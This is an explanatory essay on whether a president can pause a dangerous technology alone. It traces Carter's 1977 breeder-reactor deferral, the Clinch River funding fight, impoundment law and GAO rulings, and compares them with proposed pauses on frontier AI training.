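# Can a president pause a dangerous technology alone? Carter's 1977 breeder reactor deferral and proposed pauses on frontier AI

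## What did Carter defer in 1977, and why compare it with an AI pause?

On 7 April 1977, eleven weeks after taking office, President Jimmy Carter announced that the United States would defer two linked nuclear technologies. One was the breeder reactor, which makes more fissile fuel, usually plutonium, than it consumes. The other was reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium and uranium from spent reactor fuel. Carter's main concern was the spread of nuclear weapons, since both technologies would put plutonium, which a state can use to build a bomb, into civilian trade. Congress nevertheless kept funding the country's main breeder project, a demonstration plant near the Clinch River in Tennessee, until 1983, when it ended the project even though President Ronald Reagan supported it.

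Since 2023, researchers and politicians have called for a pause in training the most powerful AI models, and a president can seem like the obvious person to order one. Carter's deferral is a well-documented attempt at an executive moratorium, a halt that a president or an agency orders without a new law. Carter also aimed it at a technology that had not yet reached the American market, the same stage at which advocates of an AI pause would like to intervene.

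### How a breeder works, and why anyone wanted one

Ordinary nuclear power stations split uranium-235, which makes up less than one percent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, a poor fuel that becomes a good one, plutonium-239, after absorbing a neutron. *Breeder Basics* (1980), a primer by the Breeder Reactor Corporation, the electric utilities behind Clinch River, explains how a breeder uses this conversion to make fuel. A central core holds plutonium mixed with uranium, and a blanket of uranium-238 surrounds it. Each plutonium atom that splits releases heat and two or three neutrons. One neutron must split another plutonium atom to keep the reaction going. Some of the others are lost, and the rest convert uranium-238, mostly in the blanket, into new plutonium. Liquid sodium carries the heat away because water would slow the neutrons, and a plutonium breeder works best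 with fast ones.

Engineers express the gain as a breeding ratio, the fissile material produced divided by the fissile material consumed. Clinch River's planned ratio was 1.24, meaning the reactor would make 124 kilograms of fissile material for every 100 it used. According to Dickson and Arnold (1982), in *Design of the Clinch River Breeder Reactor Plant Heterogeneous Core*, the project did not adopt the core that could reach this ratio until January 1979. The earlier core, still the official design when Carter spoke, had a goal of 1.2. With the plutonium available for the first loadings, its ratio would have been 1.15 at the start and 1.08 in steady running, a surplus of 8 kilograms per 100. The Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency that then promoted nuclear power, had led the public to expect a larger surplus. Sokolski (2019), in *The Rise and Demise of the Clinch River Breeder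 Reactor*, recalls a riddle from one of the agency's publications in which Johnny uses three truckloads of plutonium to power New York for a year and has four truckloads left.

The plutonium a breeder makes stays inside the spent fuel until a reprocessing plant extracts it. A breeder programme therefore needs reprocessing, and to that extent Carter's deferrals of breeders and of reprocessing were one policy.

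Breeders seemed worth the trouble because people believed uranium would run short. Sokolski traces this belief to 1945, when scientists thought uranium-235 was too scarce to generate electricity on a large scale. By around 1970, the Atomic Energy Commission was forecasting 1,000 American reactors by 2000. According to the Breeder Reactor Corporation, conventional reactors used only about 1 percent of the energy in uranium, while a breeder would use 60 percent, which would stretch the supply from decades to centuries. The corporation also cited a government estimate that a seven-year delay would cost the country between $7 billion and $20 billion.

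Carter's own advisers were less sure. James Schlesinger, who ran energy policy in the White House, had asked a committee of breeder supporters and opponents for a review, and reported the result in a *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant (Schlesinger) to President Carter*. The answer depended almost entirely on assumptions about uranium supply and electricity demand. If the country had 1.8 million tons of uranium, it needed the existing breeder programme. If it had 3.7 million tons, commercial breeders would arrive shortly after the turn of the century if electricity demand grew by 3.3 percent a year after 2000, but could wait until about 2010 if it grew by 1.5 percent. All of these cases assumed 400,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. The United States had 103 reactors that year, about a tenth of the commission's forecast, so the people who thought there was time to wait had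 the stronger case, although nobody could have known that in 1977.

### Why separated plutonium worried two presidents

Plutonium and uranium are different elements, so they can be separated chemically. Schlesinger described this to Carter as easier than separating uranium-235 from uranium-238, which are the same element and require an enrichment plant that sorts atoms by a small difference in weight. A country with a civilian reprocessing plant could therefore stockpile plutonium for peaceful reasons and later decide to use it in bombs. India had set off a nuclear explosion in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor. Theft was also a worry. *Carter Administration and the Evolution of American Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy, 1977–1981* recounts that a 1977 Mitre Corporation study linked civilian nuclear technology to a greater risk of terrorism.

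Gerald Ford, Carter's Republican predecessor, acted on these fears first. In the *Statement on Nuclear Policy* (1976), issued on 28 October, Ford called the double use of plutonium "the root of the problem". He decided that the country should stop regarding reprocessing as a "necessary and inevitable step" and directed federal agencies to delay its commercialization until the uncertainties were resolved. He also asked all nations not to export reprocessing and enrichment technology for at least three years. The United States by then supplied less than half of the world's reactor exports, and Ford believed that no country could control the spread of reprocessing alone. None of the principal decisions he listed concerned the breeder.

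Election politics played some part in the timing. Ford spoke five days before the vote. Carter had already promised, in San Diego on 25 September, to stop a reprocessing plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, until it was safe and the country needed it, and then to let it run only on a multinational basis. Rossin, a critic of the policy whose account PBS published, writes that the few people who noticed the speech took it for campaign rhetoric.

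### The decisions of 7 April 1977

Carter announced seven decisions in the *Nuclear Power Policy Statement on Decisions Reached Following a Review* (1977). They concerned private companies, a federal research programme and foreign governments, and his power over each was different.

Carter said he would "defer indefinitely" commercial reprocessing and the recycling of plutonium. The Barnwell plant, then under construction, would receive "neither Federal encouragement nor funding". He was refusing to help, but nothing in his wording forbade a company from finishing a plant with its own money. What happened to Barnwell depended on later decisions by other people.

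Carter would give priority in the federal programme to alternative breeder designs and "defer the date when breeder reactors would be put into commercial use". He did not name Clinch River, although his advisers had argued about it directly. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, urged him in a *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)* to remove the project from the budget or cut it sharply. The energy agency had requested $41 million more for it than the previous year, and Brzezinski doubted that the Germans, French, Brazilians, Pakistanis or Japanese would take American appeals for restraint seriously if spending rose. Schlesinger's milder proposal was to complete the design and licensing, delay construction, and decide within two years whether to abandon the plant or adapt it to a safer fuel cycle. Both men thus treated Clinch River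 partly as a signal to other countries, and its value as a signal depended on whether Carter could make the cut last.

The remaining decisions concerned other countries. The United States would keep its embargo on exports of enrichment and reprocessing equipment, produce more enriched uranium so that customers had less reason to want plutonium, and open talks on safer fuel cycles. Later that month the White House conceded, in the *Fact Sheet on the Proposed Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy Act of 1977*, that "there is no such thing as an effective unilateral non-proliferation policy". The United States had some leverage, since the proposed act would require its consent before anyone reprocessed fuel it had exported. But it had no power over programmes that did not depend on American supplies. France had run a 250-megawatt demonstration breeder since 1973 and went on to build a successor nearly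 five times as large.

### Who paid for Clinch River

Congress first authorized the Clinch River project in 1970, as a joint venture of the federal government and the electric utilities. The plant was to deliver 350 megawatts to the grid of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, and to show that larger commercial breeders would work. President Richard Nixon championed it. Sokolski attributes his support more to politics than to economics, arguing that Nixon wanted jobs and a big-science success while Congress was cancelling his supersonic airliner. Sokolski later campaigned against the reactor, so his reading of Nixon's motives deserves some caution, though he draws on the recollections of David Freeman, a Nixon adviser who attended the deciding meeting.

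Accounts of the original bargain differ. Sokolski writes that the utilities offered $257 million towards a cost of about $400 million, well over half. In the message that the U.S. Senate printed as *Veto—S. 1811* (1977), Carter gave a 1970 estimate of $450 million, of which the government would pay $250 million. By November 1977 the estimate exceeded $2.2 billion and the federal share had reached $2 billion, or about 90%. In 1980 the Breeder Reactor Corporation put the total at $2.88 billion, with the utilities still contributing $257 million, equipment makers and researchers $10 million, and the Treasury the rest. The government had in effect promised to cover any overruns, because the utilities had promised only a fixed sum.

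Federal spending normally requires two laws. An authorization permits a programme and sets its terms, and an appropriation provides the money, usually for a single year. Congress passes both, and the president may sign or veto each bill only as a whole. A two-thirds vote in both chambers overrides a veto. When Carter vetoed an authorization bill in November 1977 because of Clinch River, he could point out that Congress had already appropriated the money for most of the other programmes in it, so they would continue. The separation between the two laws could also work against him, because vetoing an authorization does not cancel money that a different law provides.

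### Breeder research continued

Carter deferred the breeder in 1977, but many people mistakenly believe he banned it, or even banned research on it. Two weeks after the announcement, the conservative Heritage Foundation's paper *Carter's Energy Program* (1977) already described an "outright ban" on the liquid-metal breeder, the type planned for Clinch River.

Work on breeder reactors continued after Carter's 1977 deferral. On 2 December 1977, he ordered a breeder reactor in Pennsylvania to full power by writing on a blackboard in the Oval Office that was wired to the reactor's control room. The transcript, *Shippingport Light Water Breeder Reactor Remarks* (1977), records him congratulating the engineers on "this remarkable technological achievement". The Shippingport reactor bred uranium-233 from thorium and used no plutonium fuel, so it suited his preference for alternative designs. But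 work on plutonium breeders went on too. In his veto message the month before, Carter had committed to further research on the liquid-metal type. An experimental breeder in Idaho ran throughout his term, and the government completed a large test reactor for breeder fuels in Washington State. The Clinch River design also kept improving, and physicists tested its new core in a mock-up until April 1978, a year into the deferral.

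Congress was more responsible than Carter for some of this activity. But the base research was his own policy, and he continued to support it while opposing the Clinch River plant. In a later *Clinch River Breeder Reactor Statement*, he called the project "a shameful waste" but praised a Senate committee for approving a programme to keep breeder technology available in case the country needed it. Carter wanted to prevent the move from laboratory research to a commercial plutonium industry.

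### What a pause on frontier AI would stop

A frontier pause is a temporary or conditional halt or cap on training AI models above a stated level of capability or computation. Frontier training, which produces the most capable models, uses many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust the numbers inside a model until it performs better. Under a pause, companies could still sell their existing models and train smaller ones. Carter left research alone and tried to hold back commercial use. A frontier pause would do nearly the reverse, because its advocates think that making the model is itself dangerous.

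The idea became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. The leading companies continued training.

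A current proposal for an AI pause comes from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont. In a Senate speech in early December 2026, he called AI a "national emergency" and asked Congress to pause advanced AI by law and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, pointed out that only a president can formally declare such an emergency. Sanders will, however, have a Senate majority behind him when he tries again in January.

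Carter wanted restraint over Congress's resistance, but today the demand for restraint comes from the Senate floor and the president opposes it. Donald Trump has rejected a slowdown because he sees AI as a contest with China, even though leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google support a coordinated one, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). His executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and officials gain no authority to block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

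A future president may take another view, but would still face a more basic difference between AI and the breeder. Clinch River depended on appropriations and would have run out of money if Congress had done nothing. Private firms pay for most frontier AI training and need no federal licence to do it, so it will continue if Congress and the president do nothing. This raises the question of who must act to continue or stop each activity.

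## Could Carter stop the reactor on his own?

In April 1977 the Clinch River reactor still had money Congress had appropriated for the year, and the president was legally required to spend it. Over the next eleven months Carter held back part of the money, planned to use more of it to shut down most of the project, and vetoed a bill that authorized further spending. He slowed the project considerably but did not stop it, largely because Congress's auditor ruled that he could not do so under existing law.

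### The rules for withholding money

Impoundment is any executive action or inaction that keeps an agency from spending money Congress has appropriated. Nixon impounded large sums for programmes he disliked, and Congress responded with the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. The Act permits two forms of impoundment.

A rescission cancels money permanently. The president may propose one and withhold the money for 45 days while Congress is in session, but must then release it unless Congress has passed a law approving the cancellation. A budget deferral only delays spending. As the act stood in 1977, a president could report a deferral and keep it in force until the end of the fiscal year unless the House or the Senate voted against it. Congress could therefore block a rescission by doing nothing, but one chamber had to vote to stop a deferral.

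Carter used both on 18 May 1977. His *Budget Rescission and Deferrals Message to the Congress* (Carter, 1977) proposed to rescind $126.2 million for a Navy hydrofoil programme and reported a deferral of $31.8 million for Clinch River. The deferral was small because it covered only a waiting period. The next day Congress received the real plan from Robert Fri, acting head of the Energy Research and Development Administration, which had taken over the reactor programme from the Atomic Energy Commission. The agency would cancel construction, component manufacture and licensing, and would finish only the "systems design", about 60 percent of the total design work.

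Fri sent this notice to Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The law gave the committee 45 days to review any change to the project's contracts. During that time, the agency would commit as little new money as it prudently could, and then it would start making cuts.

### A design study was not a reactor

Two senators on the committee, Henry Jackson of Washington and Howard Baker of Tennessee, asked Comptroller General Elmer Staats whether Carter could stop the reactor on his own. Staats headed the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal spending for Congress. He replied with an opinion on 23 June and sent it to both chambers five days later.

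The senators suspected that Carter had disguised a rescission as a deferral. Staats (1977), in *Deferral of Appropriations for the Clinch River Breeder Reactor Project*, found that Carter had not. Staats reasoned that the 1974 act applies to money, not to programmes. If Congress appropriates a lump sum for programmes A, B and C, and an agency spends all of it on C, the agency has impounded nothing. The administration planned to spend the $31.8 million eventually, so it was only delaying the money. The act also did not allow Staats or a court to decide how an agency used money it had released.

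This seemed to let Carter release all the money and spend it on winding the project down, but Staats blocked that using two other laws. One was an old law that agencies may spend an appropriation only on the purposes Congress set for it. The other was the project's authorization, which defined those purposes.

In 1969 Congress authorized only a study of how to arrange a demonstration breeder. In 1970 it authorized the agency to enter agreements for the reactor's "research and development, design, construction, and operation". It kept that wording in 1975 but added that the work must follow criteria approved by the Joint Committee. The committee approved the latest criteria in April 1976. They described a working power plant that would demonstrate the reliability, safety and economics of breeders on a utility's grid, and specified a first core of mixed uranium and plutonium fuel.

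Staats held that these criteria had the same force as the text of the law, because the law required the project to follow them. His staff went through them line by line with the general manager of the company that represented the utilities, and concluded that a systems design would not meet the major objectives. Carter's plan would therefore have used Clinch River money for something Congress had not authorized.

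The energy agency agreed that it needed the committee's approval before it formally rewrote its contracts, but it believed it could begin cancelling work once the 45 days had passed. Staats objected that the committee would then be voting on a change the agency had already made, with money it had already committed. He read the waiting period as applying only to changes that still led to a finished plant, so in his view Fri's notice had not started it. New criteria from the committee would not have been enough either. The statute itself covered only work towards building and operating a reactor, so Carter needed Congress to pass another law.

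One reasonable objection is that an authorization is a permission, and permission to do something does not usually oblige anyone to do it. The Department of Energy, which replaced Fri's agency in late 1977, made this argument six years later, when it again wanted to close the project. GAO's *Propriety of Energy Department's terminating the Clinch River Breeder Reactor Project* (1983) conceded that the law "authorized but did not compel" the government to start. By 1977, however, the agency had chosen to start, obtained approval for its criteria and signed contracts with three partners, and GAO considered it bound by those choices. On this reasoning, a president could have declined to begin Clinch River in 1970 without asking anyone, but Carter inherited the project after the government had committed itself and needed a new law to change its purpose.

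### The cost of restarting

Staats also considered whether the halt would really be temporary. His office asked the energy agency what would happen if it stopped everything except systems design around 26 July 1977 and Congress voted on 1 December to resume the project. The agency estimated the consequences of this four-month stop under three assumptions about the reactor's licence.

| What restarting would require | Added cost | Delay to operation |
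|---|---|---|
| Licensing resumes where it stopped | $346 million | 1 to 1.5 years |
| A new licence application | $546 million | More than 3 years |
| A new site | $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion | 5 to 6 years |

The government had spent about $254 million on the project by the end of May. Even the cheapest restart would have cost more than that, and the most expensive would have raised the estimated total cost of about $2 billion by more than half.

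The cheapest case was also optimistic, because resuming licensing partway through would probably have required a law to bypass some normal steps. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licensed reactors, told GAO that after a delay of two years or more his staff would find it very hard to justify the Clinch River site. A new licence application alone would have delayed the plant by more than two years, so if the project had lost its application, it might well have lost its site too.

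Waiting for Congress would have been much cheaper. If the agency honoured its existing contracts until December and signed only essential new ones, ending the project then would cost about $61 million extra. Staats concluded that a prompt shutdown could make restarting "so costly as to outweigh its benefit", in which case the administration would have made "a major policy decision unilaterally" before Congress had debated it. He also found no sign in the documents that Carter meant to finish the plant later.

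These figures are rough, and GAO did not check them in detail. The agency that produced them was defending Carter's plan, so it had a reason to understate the cost of reversing that plan, but it had also promoted breeders for years. According to "Breeder Politics", a spring 1978 article in *The Harvard Crimson*, the agency ordered the destruction of more than 25,000 pro-breeder pamphlets after Carter changed the policy. Nobody tested the estimates, because the shutdown Carter planned for July 1977 did not happen. When GAO (1981) asked for new ones, the energy department estimated that moving the plant would delay it by 43 months and cost between $824 million and $1.65 billion, depending on the site. It gave no figure for a new licence application because it had never withdrawn the old one.

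Staats's argument depends on how much a project loses while it is paused. A half-designed reactor can lose its suppliers, its place in the licensing queue and its site. An AI company that stopped training for four months would still have its chips and data centres, and under present law it would need no licence to start again. Critics would therefore find it harder to argue that a short frontier pause amounted to a permanent decision.

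### Eight months of slow work

After the opinion, the administration kept the project going in what GAO (1978) called an "austere mode". Engineers continued to design the plant and manufacturers continued to make major components. The completed share of design, procurement and fabrication rose from 25 percent in June 1977 to about 34 percent in January 1978, and federal spending reached $362 million by February. GAO concluded that the administration was obeying the authorization and impounding no funds.

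Carter did delay the plant, mainly by leaving its licence application suspended, as it had been since April. GAO found that the schedule had slipped by at least 18 months. Of the project's 1,962 staff, 235 had left, all voluntarily. At least ten of them were key managers, including the project managers at two of the five main contractors.

Carter could not order the project to stop, but the delay might create lawful grounds for stopping it. Under the project's contract, a partner could begin to terminate the agreement if a necessary licence was more than six months late and this seriously harmed the project. GAO pointed out that the administration's own inaction might eventually satisfy this condition.

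### The veto of S. 1811

Meanwhile, Congress was deciding what to spend in the 1978 fiscal year, which began in October 1977. Carter at first got part of what he wanted. In *Public Works Appropriations Bill Statement on Signing H.R. 7553 Into Law*, Carter (1977) noted with approval that the main energy appropriation contained more than $500 million for breeders and other advanced reactors but nothing for Clinch River. But the bill also prohibited using its funds to terminate the project, according to a summary on Voteview, a database of congressional votes.

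Congress then put $80 million for Clinch River into two other bills. S. 1811 would authorize the spending, along with many other energy programmes, and a supplemental appropriation bill would add the money to that year's budget. Carter vetoed S. 1811 on 5 November.

In the message the U.S. Senate printed, Carter argued that the bill forced him to fund an obsolete and uneconomic plant and hindered his policy against the spread of nuclear weapons. He said that forecasts of the growth in nuclear electricity needed by 2000 had fallen to a third of those made in 1970, and that finishing the plant would cost taxpayers another $1.4 billion. He also objected to three clauses that would have let one chamber of Congress overrule executive decisions. He said he would consider every way to end spending on Clinch River, including the 1974 act.

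Congressional leaders had reportedly asked Carter not to use the veto. They thought it was mainly symbolic and likely to anger members whose votes he needed for his wider energy plan, according to a report from the trade magazine *Nuclear News*, reprinted in ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Clinch River in the Spotlight* (2022). The magazine's sources also said that Thomas "Tip" O'Neill, the Democratic Speaker of the House, had warned the White House that Congress could beat Carter "with a simple majority" if he signed the supplemental appropriation and then tried to rescind the Clinch River money.

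If anything, O'Neill understated the problem. Carter's opponents needed a two-thirds majority to override a veto, but they could defeat a rescission without winning any vote, by keeping either chamber from approving it. A deferral was little better for Carter, since a majority in either chamber could end it.

The veto also held up new energy programmes, including work on electric vehicles and loan guarantees for synthetic fuels, which according to *Nuclear News* could not begin without an authorization. Olin Teague, the Texas Democrat who chaired the House science committee, was particularly annoyed because he regarded the bill as a compromise. The bill withheld approval for construction until the government had worked out an effective non-proliferation programme.

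Clinch River did not need S. 1811. Its basic authority came from the 1970 law, as amended in 1975, which Carter's veto of the new bill left in force. In a letter to Teague on 5 December, GAO confirmed that its June opinion also applied to the $80 million in the supplemental bill. The Crimson reported that Senator James McClure of Idaho called the appropriation "in effect, self-authorizing".

### The money Carter signed for

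Carter signed the supplemental appropriation on 7 March 1978, so his opponents never had to override the earlier veto. Congress' *Supplemental Appropriations Act, 1978* (1978) provides $101 million for the energy agency's operating expenses, "of which $80,000,000 shall be for the Clinch River Breeder Reactor Project", and GAO's 1983 decision gives the same figure. The Crimson wrote that the project ended up with $150 million for 1978, almost twice the amount in the bill Carter had vetoed. The $150 million figure probably comes from the original House authorization bill, which included that amount for the project, according to the League of Conservation Voters' voting record *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor I* (1977).

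A second veto, of the supplemental bill, may have been Carter's best chance to stop Clinch River by himself. Just before he signed the bill, the project's director told GAO that if Carter vetoed it and Congress failed to override him, the main contractors and many of the staff would leave, which could amount to a "de facto termination". The director wanted the money and so had reason to sound alarmed, but the project had only $2.3 million in uncommitted federal funds.

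A veto would have blocked other measures Carter wanted. *Supplemental Appropriations Act, 1978 Statement on Signing H.R. 9375 Into Law* (Carter, 1978) lists some of them, including $4.5 billion for sewage treatment and $1.4 billion in disaster loans, much of it for farmers hurt by drought. He had asked for both. The bill also rescinded $462 million for two B-1 bombers, an aircraft he had decided not to put into production. Carter was not prepared to lose all this over $80 million for the reactor. The B-1 money also shows that the rescission procedure could work for him when Congress agreed.

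Carter nevertheless announced that he would use the $80 million to finish the systems design and end the rest of the project "in an orderly way". Staats had rejected this plan nine months earlier. Three days after the announcement, GAO (1978) wrote to Schlesinger, by then secretary of energy, that it would disallow any such spending. It asked him to warn the officials who certified the department's payments that they would have to repay the money themselves and could expect no relief, since they had been given notice. Even if Carter could tolerate a dispute with Congress, a civil servant would think hard before signing a voucher for several million dollars on those terms.

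The department continued the project. Carter requested only $13.4 million for the following year, all of it for termination, while fully resuming the project would have required at least $242 million. A year later, GAO (1979) described a "stalemate" in which Congress kept funding the project while the administration tried to end it.

### Would Carter's method be lawful today?

The law on budget deferrals has changed since then, mostly to presidents' disadvantage. The change began with an immigration case, *INS v. Chadha* (1983). The law at issue let one chamber of Congress reverse an executive decision to let someone stay in the country, and the House had used it to order a man deported. The Supreme Court held that Congress can take such an action only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the president. Carter had raised a similar objection to S. 1811.

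The ruling also undermined the 1974 act, which let either chamber of Congress vote to stop a deferral. For a time it seemed that presidents might keep the power to defer without that check. When Reagan deferred housing and community development money in 1986, several cities and others sued. In *City of New Haven v. United States* (1987), the federal appeals court in Washington decided that Congress would not have granted the power without the check, and struck down both. Congress wrote the result into the statute later that year.

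GAO's *Impoundment Control Act* explains that a president may now defer spending only to provide for contingencies, to achieve savings from greater efficiency or changed requirements, or where another law specifically allows it. Disagreeing with the programme is not one of these grounds, so Carter's deferral would almost certainly be unlawful today. He could argue that the 45-day waiting period was a law that specifically allowed a delay, but Staats had already found that the period did not apply to a plan to abandon the plant.

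Staats treated criteria approved by a congressional committee as part of the law. *Chadha* would help Carter dispute that, since a committee can hardly have a power that the Court denied to an entire chamber. But the authorization itself mentioned construction and operation, so Staats could probably have reached the same conclusion without the criteria.

A president may still ask Congress to rescind funding for policy reasons and withhold the money for 45 days. Donald Trump has cancelled spending without a vote by making the request so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before the 45 days end, a tactic critics call a pocket rescission. He cancelled $4.9 billion in foreign aid this way in 2025, according to The UnPopulist's *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services* (2026). On 25 September 2026, five days before the fiscal year ended,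 he announced the cancellation of another $810 million for health, education and other programmes.

The White House argues that the 1974 act does not expressly forbid the practice. GAO rejected this argument within days. In *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026), GAO reasoned that the act requires the president to release the money unless Congress completes a rescission bill, and that letting the money expire does not count as releasing it. GAO's reading is more natural, because otherwise any president could cancel expiring funds by waiting until September.

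GAO may still find its view hard to enforce. Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026) reports that White House officials do not consider themselves bound by GAO, and that its opinion will probably have little effect unless GAO sues. In the 2025 case, the Supreme Court let the cancellation go ahead, finding that the administration had made "a sufficient showing" that the act did not permit the lawsuit. The Court added that its order was not a final ruling on the merits, which left the legality of pocket rescissions undecided. The National Urban League and several local housing groups have challenged part of the 2026 cancellation, according to Roll Call's *Housing groups challenge Trump funding clawback* (2026).

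Even if the courts eventually allow pocket rescissions, one would not have helped Carter. Congress made the $80 million for Clinch River available "until expended", so he could not have waited for the money to expire. Congress could protect other programmes by using the same wording.

A president in Carter's position today could lawfully leave the reactor out of the budget request, veto bills that funded it and ask Congress to rescind any remaining funds. Withholding the money because of a policy disagreement would be unlawful. Spending it on closing the project would also be unlawful if Staats was right. All of these actions involve federal money, which pays for little frontier AI training. Carter could have lawfully ended the project at any time if Congress had agreed, but it kept voting for the reactor even though his party held large majorities in both chambers.

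## Why did Congress keep paying for it?

Participants and historians have variously attributed Congress's support for the reactor to jobs in Tennessee, contracts for the nuclear industry, fear of an energy shortage and Carter's own mistakes. All of these played a part, but judging by the votes, some seem to have mattered more than others.

### The votes of 1975 and 1977

The League of Conservation Voters (LCV), an environmental group that scores members of Congress on their votes, recorded four attempts to stop the reactor or limit its cost to taxpayers. The first, described in LCV's *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor* (1975), took place while Ford was president, and the other three followed Carter's announcement. LCV's *Nuclear Breeder Reactor* (1977) gives the Senate vote as both 37–48 and 38–49, and Voteview's *Key Vote 95th Congress > Senate > Vote 275* supports the second count.

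| Date | Chamber | Proposal | For–against | Members who would have had to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June 1975 | House | Remove money for early construction orders | 136–227 | 46 |
| 11 July 1977 | Senate | Provide only $33 million, to close the project | 38–49 | 6 |
| 20 September 1977 | House | Provide only $33 million, to close the project | 162–246 | 43 |
| 21 September 1977 | House | Make industry pay at least half of any cost above $2.5 billion | 196–206 | 6 |

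Carter's opposition seems to have changed few votes in the House. In 1975, under a president who supported the reactor, 37 percent of the members who voted wanted to remove the early construction money. In 1977, with Carter threatening a veto, 40 percent voted to end the project. The comparison is rough, because the 1975 amendment was milder and 70 members missed the vote.

Carter's side did have more than a third of each chamber, enough to sustain a veto. After he vetoed S. 1811 in November 1977, the president of the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of private utilities, urged Congress to override him, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Energy report* (1977). Going by the earlier votes, the reactor's supporters would have had 60 percent of the House and 56 percent of the Senate, short of the two-thirds they needed in each. So they had to attach the reactor's funding to larger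 bills that Carter wanted to sign.

The House and Senate also disagreed. According to LCV, Christopher Dodd of Connecticut offered the House a middle option of $75 million, which would have paid for design and components but no construction. The Harvard Crimson reported that the House chose the full $150 million and the Senate $75 million, and that negotiators settled on $80 million. In both 1978 and 1979, the Senate energy committee accepted a version of Carter's policy and the full House rejected one.

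Members of Congress could vote against Clinch River without opposing breeder research, because closing the project would not have cut the other breeder funding in either bill. The Senate bill contained another $333 million for breeder research, and the energy agency's budget in the House bill included $450 million for work on other types of breeder.

### Jobs in Tennessee and research money in Idaho

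Tennessee's members of Congress from both parties led the defence of the reactor. Howard Baker, a Republican who became Senate minority leader in 1977, had the support of Jim Sasser, a Democrat. In the House, Marilyn Lloyd, a Democrat, represented the district where the plant was to be built, and many of the project's workers lived in the district of Al Gore, a first-term Democrat.

Baker had fought for Oak Ridge before. When the Nixon administration cut another breeder programme there in 1973, he and Bill Brock, then Tennessee's other senator, promised to restore the money. They said openly that their main reason was that about 700 people would lose their jobs.

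Local interests may have outweighed ideology, which would explain why the fight divided people who usually agreed. Frank Church of Idaho, who had guided the Wilderness Act of 1964 through the Senate, became one of the reactor's chief defenders. Edward Teller, a physicist and one of the best-known advocates of nuclear power, called the reactor obsolete.

But Tennessee could not save the breeder that Nixon had cut, a molten-salt reactor, which dissolves its fuel in the liquid that carries away the heat. *Fast Reactor Development in the United States* (Cochran, Feiveson and von Hippel, 2009) recounts that the government stopped the work in January 1973, revived it a year later, rejected a $720 million proposal to expand it, and in 1976 ordered Oak Ridge to close it for budgetary reasons. The next year, S. 1811 cancelled earlier authorizations for planning molten-salt breeders. According to Voteview,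 the same bill barred the government from spending money to end Clinch River or plan its end.

Baker had supported both reactors. One important difference was that the Atomic Energy Commission had already committed to the liquid-metal design and recruited utilities and manufacturers to build it. Local politicians had much more success defending a project that the responsible agency and a national industry also wanted.

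Tennessee also had only eight of the 435 seats in the House, where the reactor's funding was safest. Baker sat in the Senate, which gave the reactor less money and came closer to ending it. His influence grew after Republicans won the Senate in 1980, but it cannot explain much of the 1977 result. The reactor's strongest support came from the House science committee, where Lloyd had allies from Texas, Washington State, New York and California.

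Church's motives are harder to judge. White House aides had expected him to oppose the reactor. When he did not, they pointed to the $500 million in research grants that Idaho would receive for its experimental breeders if Clinch River survived. Church said Idaho's two breeders had produced power and plutonium safely for twenty years. That overstated their safety record, since 40 to 50 percent of the first one's core had melted during an experiment in 1955.

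The aides were not neutral, since they had just lost an ally. The Senate bill funded breeder research separately from the plant, so closing Clinch River would not have cost Idaho that money, at least that year. The second Idaho reactor outlived Clinch River by more than a decade. Church also asked for only half of what the Senate committee had approved. His amendment would keep the staff employed while engineers redesigned the reactor, but would not allow construction to start. Idaho's interest may have made him more willing to defend breeders, but he also had his own policy.

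### Contracts and the industry's fixed share

*The Technology Pork Barrel* (Cohen, Noll and colleagues, 1991) offers an explanation that applies beyond two states. The five economists wrote case histories of six federal programmes, including the space shuttle and the supersonic airliner. They asked what each programme achieved for its cost, and what political incentives led officials to continue, change or end it.

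Michaud, in *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*, interviewed Cohen, one of the two lead authors, about the results. Cohen counted a programme as a failure if officials carried on after learning that it probably would not work, not just because it never paid off commercially. In the 1960s, she said, planners had expected electricity use to grow quickly, uranium to run short and the market for ordinary reactors to boom. By 1975 none of this was still true, and she thought the government should have returned to small-scale research. Instead, it spent eight more years trying to build Clinch River and cut research to help pay for it. Cohen believed that the reactor survived because it was a pork barrel, a project that politicians value for the money it brings to their districts. "This was not just Tennessee," she said, pointing to the project's subcontractors all over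 the country.

The government had tried to guard against this by making industry share the cost. In theory, private partners will leave a bad project, ending it. Cohen and Noll (1995), in *Privatizing Public Research*, argue that this may work for small projects, but a big one with many employees becomes too politically important to abandon. Congress then changes the terms and takes on more of the cost. They give Clinch River as an example.

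Cost figures from Cochran and colleagues fit this argument well. In September 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission expected the plant to cost $699 million, of which the utilities would pay about 40 percent. By 1974 the estimate had reached $1.7 billion, and the utilities' contribution, fixed at $257 million, covered only 15 percent.

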